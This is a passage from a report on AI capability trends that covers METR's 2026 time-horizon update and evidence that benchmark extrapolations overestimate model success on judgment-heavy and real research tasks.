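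METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week.

Models improved less on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two examples from MIT Technology Review. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve fitted to automatically graded software tasks would probably overestimate success on such work.

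Company data suggest the same for everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If success fell with task length at the same rate in both settings, models would succeed only about 16% of the time at OpenAI on tasks of the length for which the extrapolated curve predicts 80%. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation being too high rather than from the difference between benchmark tasks and real work.
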